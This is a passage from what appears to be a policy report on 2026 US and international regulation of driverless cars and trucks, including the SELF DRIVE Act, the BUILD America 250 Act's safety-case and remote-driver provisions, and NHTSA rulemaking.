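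States that allow driverless cars are adding rules. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes a new Texas law on the safety of driverless vehicles. It also mentions that in spring 2026 one Waymo tried to go the wrong way in a Houston carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that driverless trucks have met public pushback and lawsuits as they move from testing to regular use.

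International law used to be an obstacle too. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which binds most European countries but not the United States, requires a driver to be in control of the vehicle at all times. A 2016 amendment allowed automated systems that a driver could override or switch off, and another in 2022 let countries authorise driverless cars.

Congress has considered two main bills. One, the SELF DRIVE Act, would set federal safety standards, override state laws on automated vehicles and let manufacturers leave out steering wheels (Bloomberg Government, *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads*, 2026). A House subcommittee approved it in February by 12 to 11. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat who had co-sponsored the bill, withdrew her support and voted against it (Smart Cities Dive, 2026). State authority was one of the main disputes. The Center for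 Auto Safety, a consumer group, had testified to the subcommittee in January that some of the proposals before it would eliminate state and local laws that protect road users (Brooks, 2026). The bill then stalled. It was not among the measures listed in *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (House Committee on Energy and Commerce, 2026), the record of the full committee's votes on 21 May.

The other bill, the BUILD America 250 Act, is a $580 billion transport package with a section on driverless trucks and buses. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain its main provisions, although only a House committee had passed it, by 62 votes to 2:

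- Manufacturers would have to show, in a documented safety case, that a vehicle performs at least as safely as one with a human driver.
- A person would have to be on board when the vehicle carries hazardous materials or mainly children.
- Remote drivers would need a commercial licence and would have to work in the United States.

The rule about school buses and hazardous loads keeps a human on board where a failure would do the most harm. That is sensible while there is little evidence, but nobody has shown that a person on board would make those trips safer. Congress should require a test of that before making the rule permanent.

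The bill had not become law by the November midterms, which gave Democrats control of the House. Campaigners want it dropped, but Rick Larsen, who will probably chair the transport committee, has said there is no time to start from scratch (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so supporters would then have to reintroduce both.

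Regulators may change the rules for driverless cars before Congress acts. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration is working on requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (2026) reports that NHTSA's head said in July the agency would "absolutely" consider allowing driverless cars without steering wheels.
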